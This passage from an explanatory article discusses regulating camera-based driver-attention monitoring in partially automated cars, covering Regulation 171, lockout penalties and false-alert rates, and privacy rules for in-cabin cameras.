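Carmakers have mostly defended what they already do. Ford says BlueCruise follows industry standards, and Tesla says its drivers know they are responsible. Both points are compatible with a mandate, since a company that already monitors its drivers well would have little to change. A common minimum standard would also protect that company from losing customers to a rival whose cars give fewer reminders.

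When rules are precise, carmakers may treat the legal minimum as a target. A figure such as 200 milliseconds is easy to test and satisfy, whether or not it gives a driver enough time to understand the traffic. But Sidley, writing about China's proposed rules for more highly automated cars, warns that broad requirements without objective criteria can give the approving authority a great deal of discretion. Regulation 171 sets exact times for a single long lapse but uses general language for repeated short ones, so the approving authority decides how strictly to treat the behaviour seen in San Antonio.

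### When should a car lock its driver out?

A lockout can deter misuse, but it would punish careful drivers if it were based on false alerts. Which alerts count toward a lockout matters more than how long the lockout lasts. If the car counts only the alerts that drivers ignore, it won't lock out careful drivers, but it also won't lock out anyone who answers every alert and then looks down again. If it counts every alert, it catches those people but may also lock out someone who has done nothing wrong.

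The detector in the earlier example gives a fully attentive driver 20 false alerts an hour, or about 3.3 every ten minutes. AAA's test drivers could receive about 46 alerts in ten minutes. A rule that locks drivers out after ten alerts in ten minutes would lock out the AAA drivers within a few minutes. If the false alerts came at random, it would lock out the attentive driver in about one of every 400 ten-minute periods.

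False alerts are concentrated among drivers whose sunglasses, posture or facial features make the camera less accurate, and those drivers could lose the system on every trip. A carmaker could stop low-confidence alerts from counting toward the penalty, as long as drivers could not then avoid it by covering the camera.

Drivers might also argue that a lockout makes them less safe because it removes steering assistance. That argument is weakened by the fact that studies have not measured a crash benefit from partial automation. It is stronger for a drowsy driver, because lane centering may be keeping the car on the road. A drowsy driver therefore needs a safe stop before any penalty.

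### Monitoring without surveillance

Regulation 171 requires a car to track the driver's gaze, which in practice means a camera pointed at the driver's face. EU law requires distraction warning systems to work as a closed loop. They may not record continuously, must delete data immediately after processing it, and may not share it with third parties. Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to explain to owners how to manage their privacy while using the system.

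These protections conflict with the demand for better evidence. If the two Fords had deleted all their data immediately, the NTSB would have learned much less about what their drivers were doing. One compromise would be to keep a few seconds of gaze data only when a crash occurs, as crash recorders already do for speed and braking, though insurers and police would still want access to that data.

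A system approved under Regulation 171 may not start unless it can monitor the driver, so a driver who objects to monitoring can avoid it only by driving without the automation.
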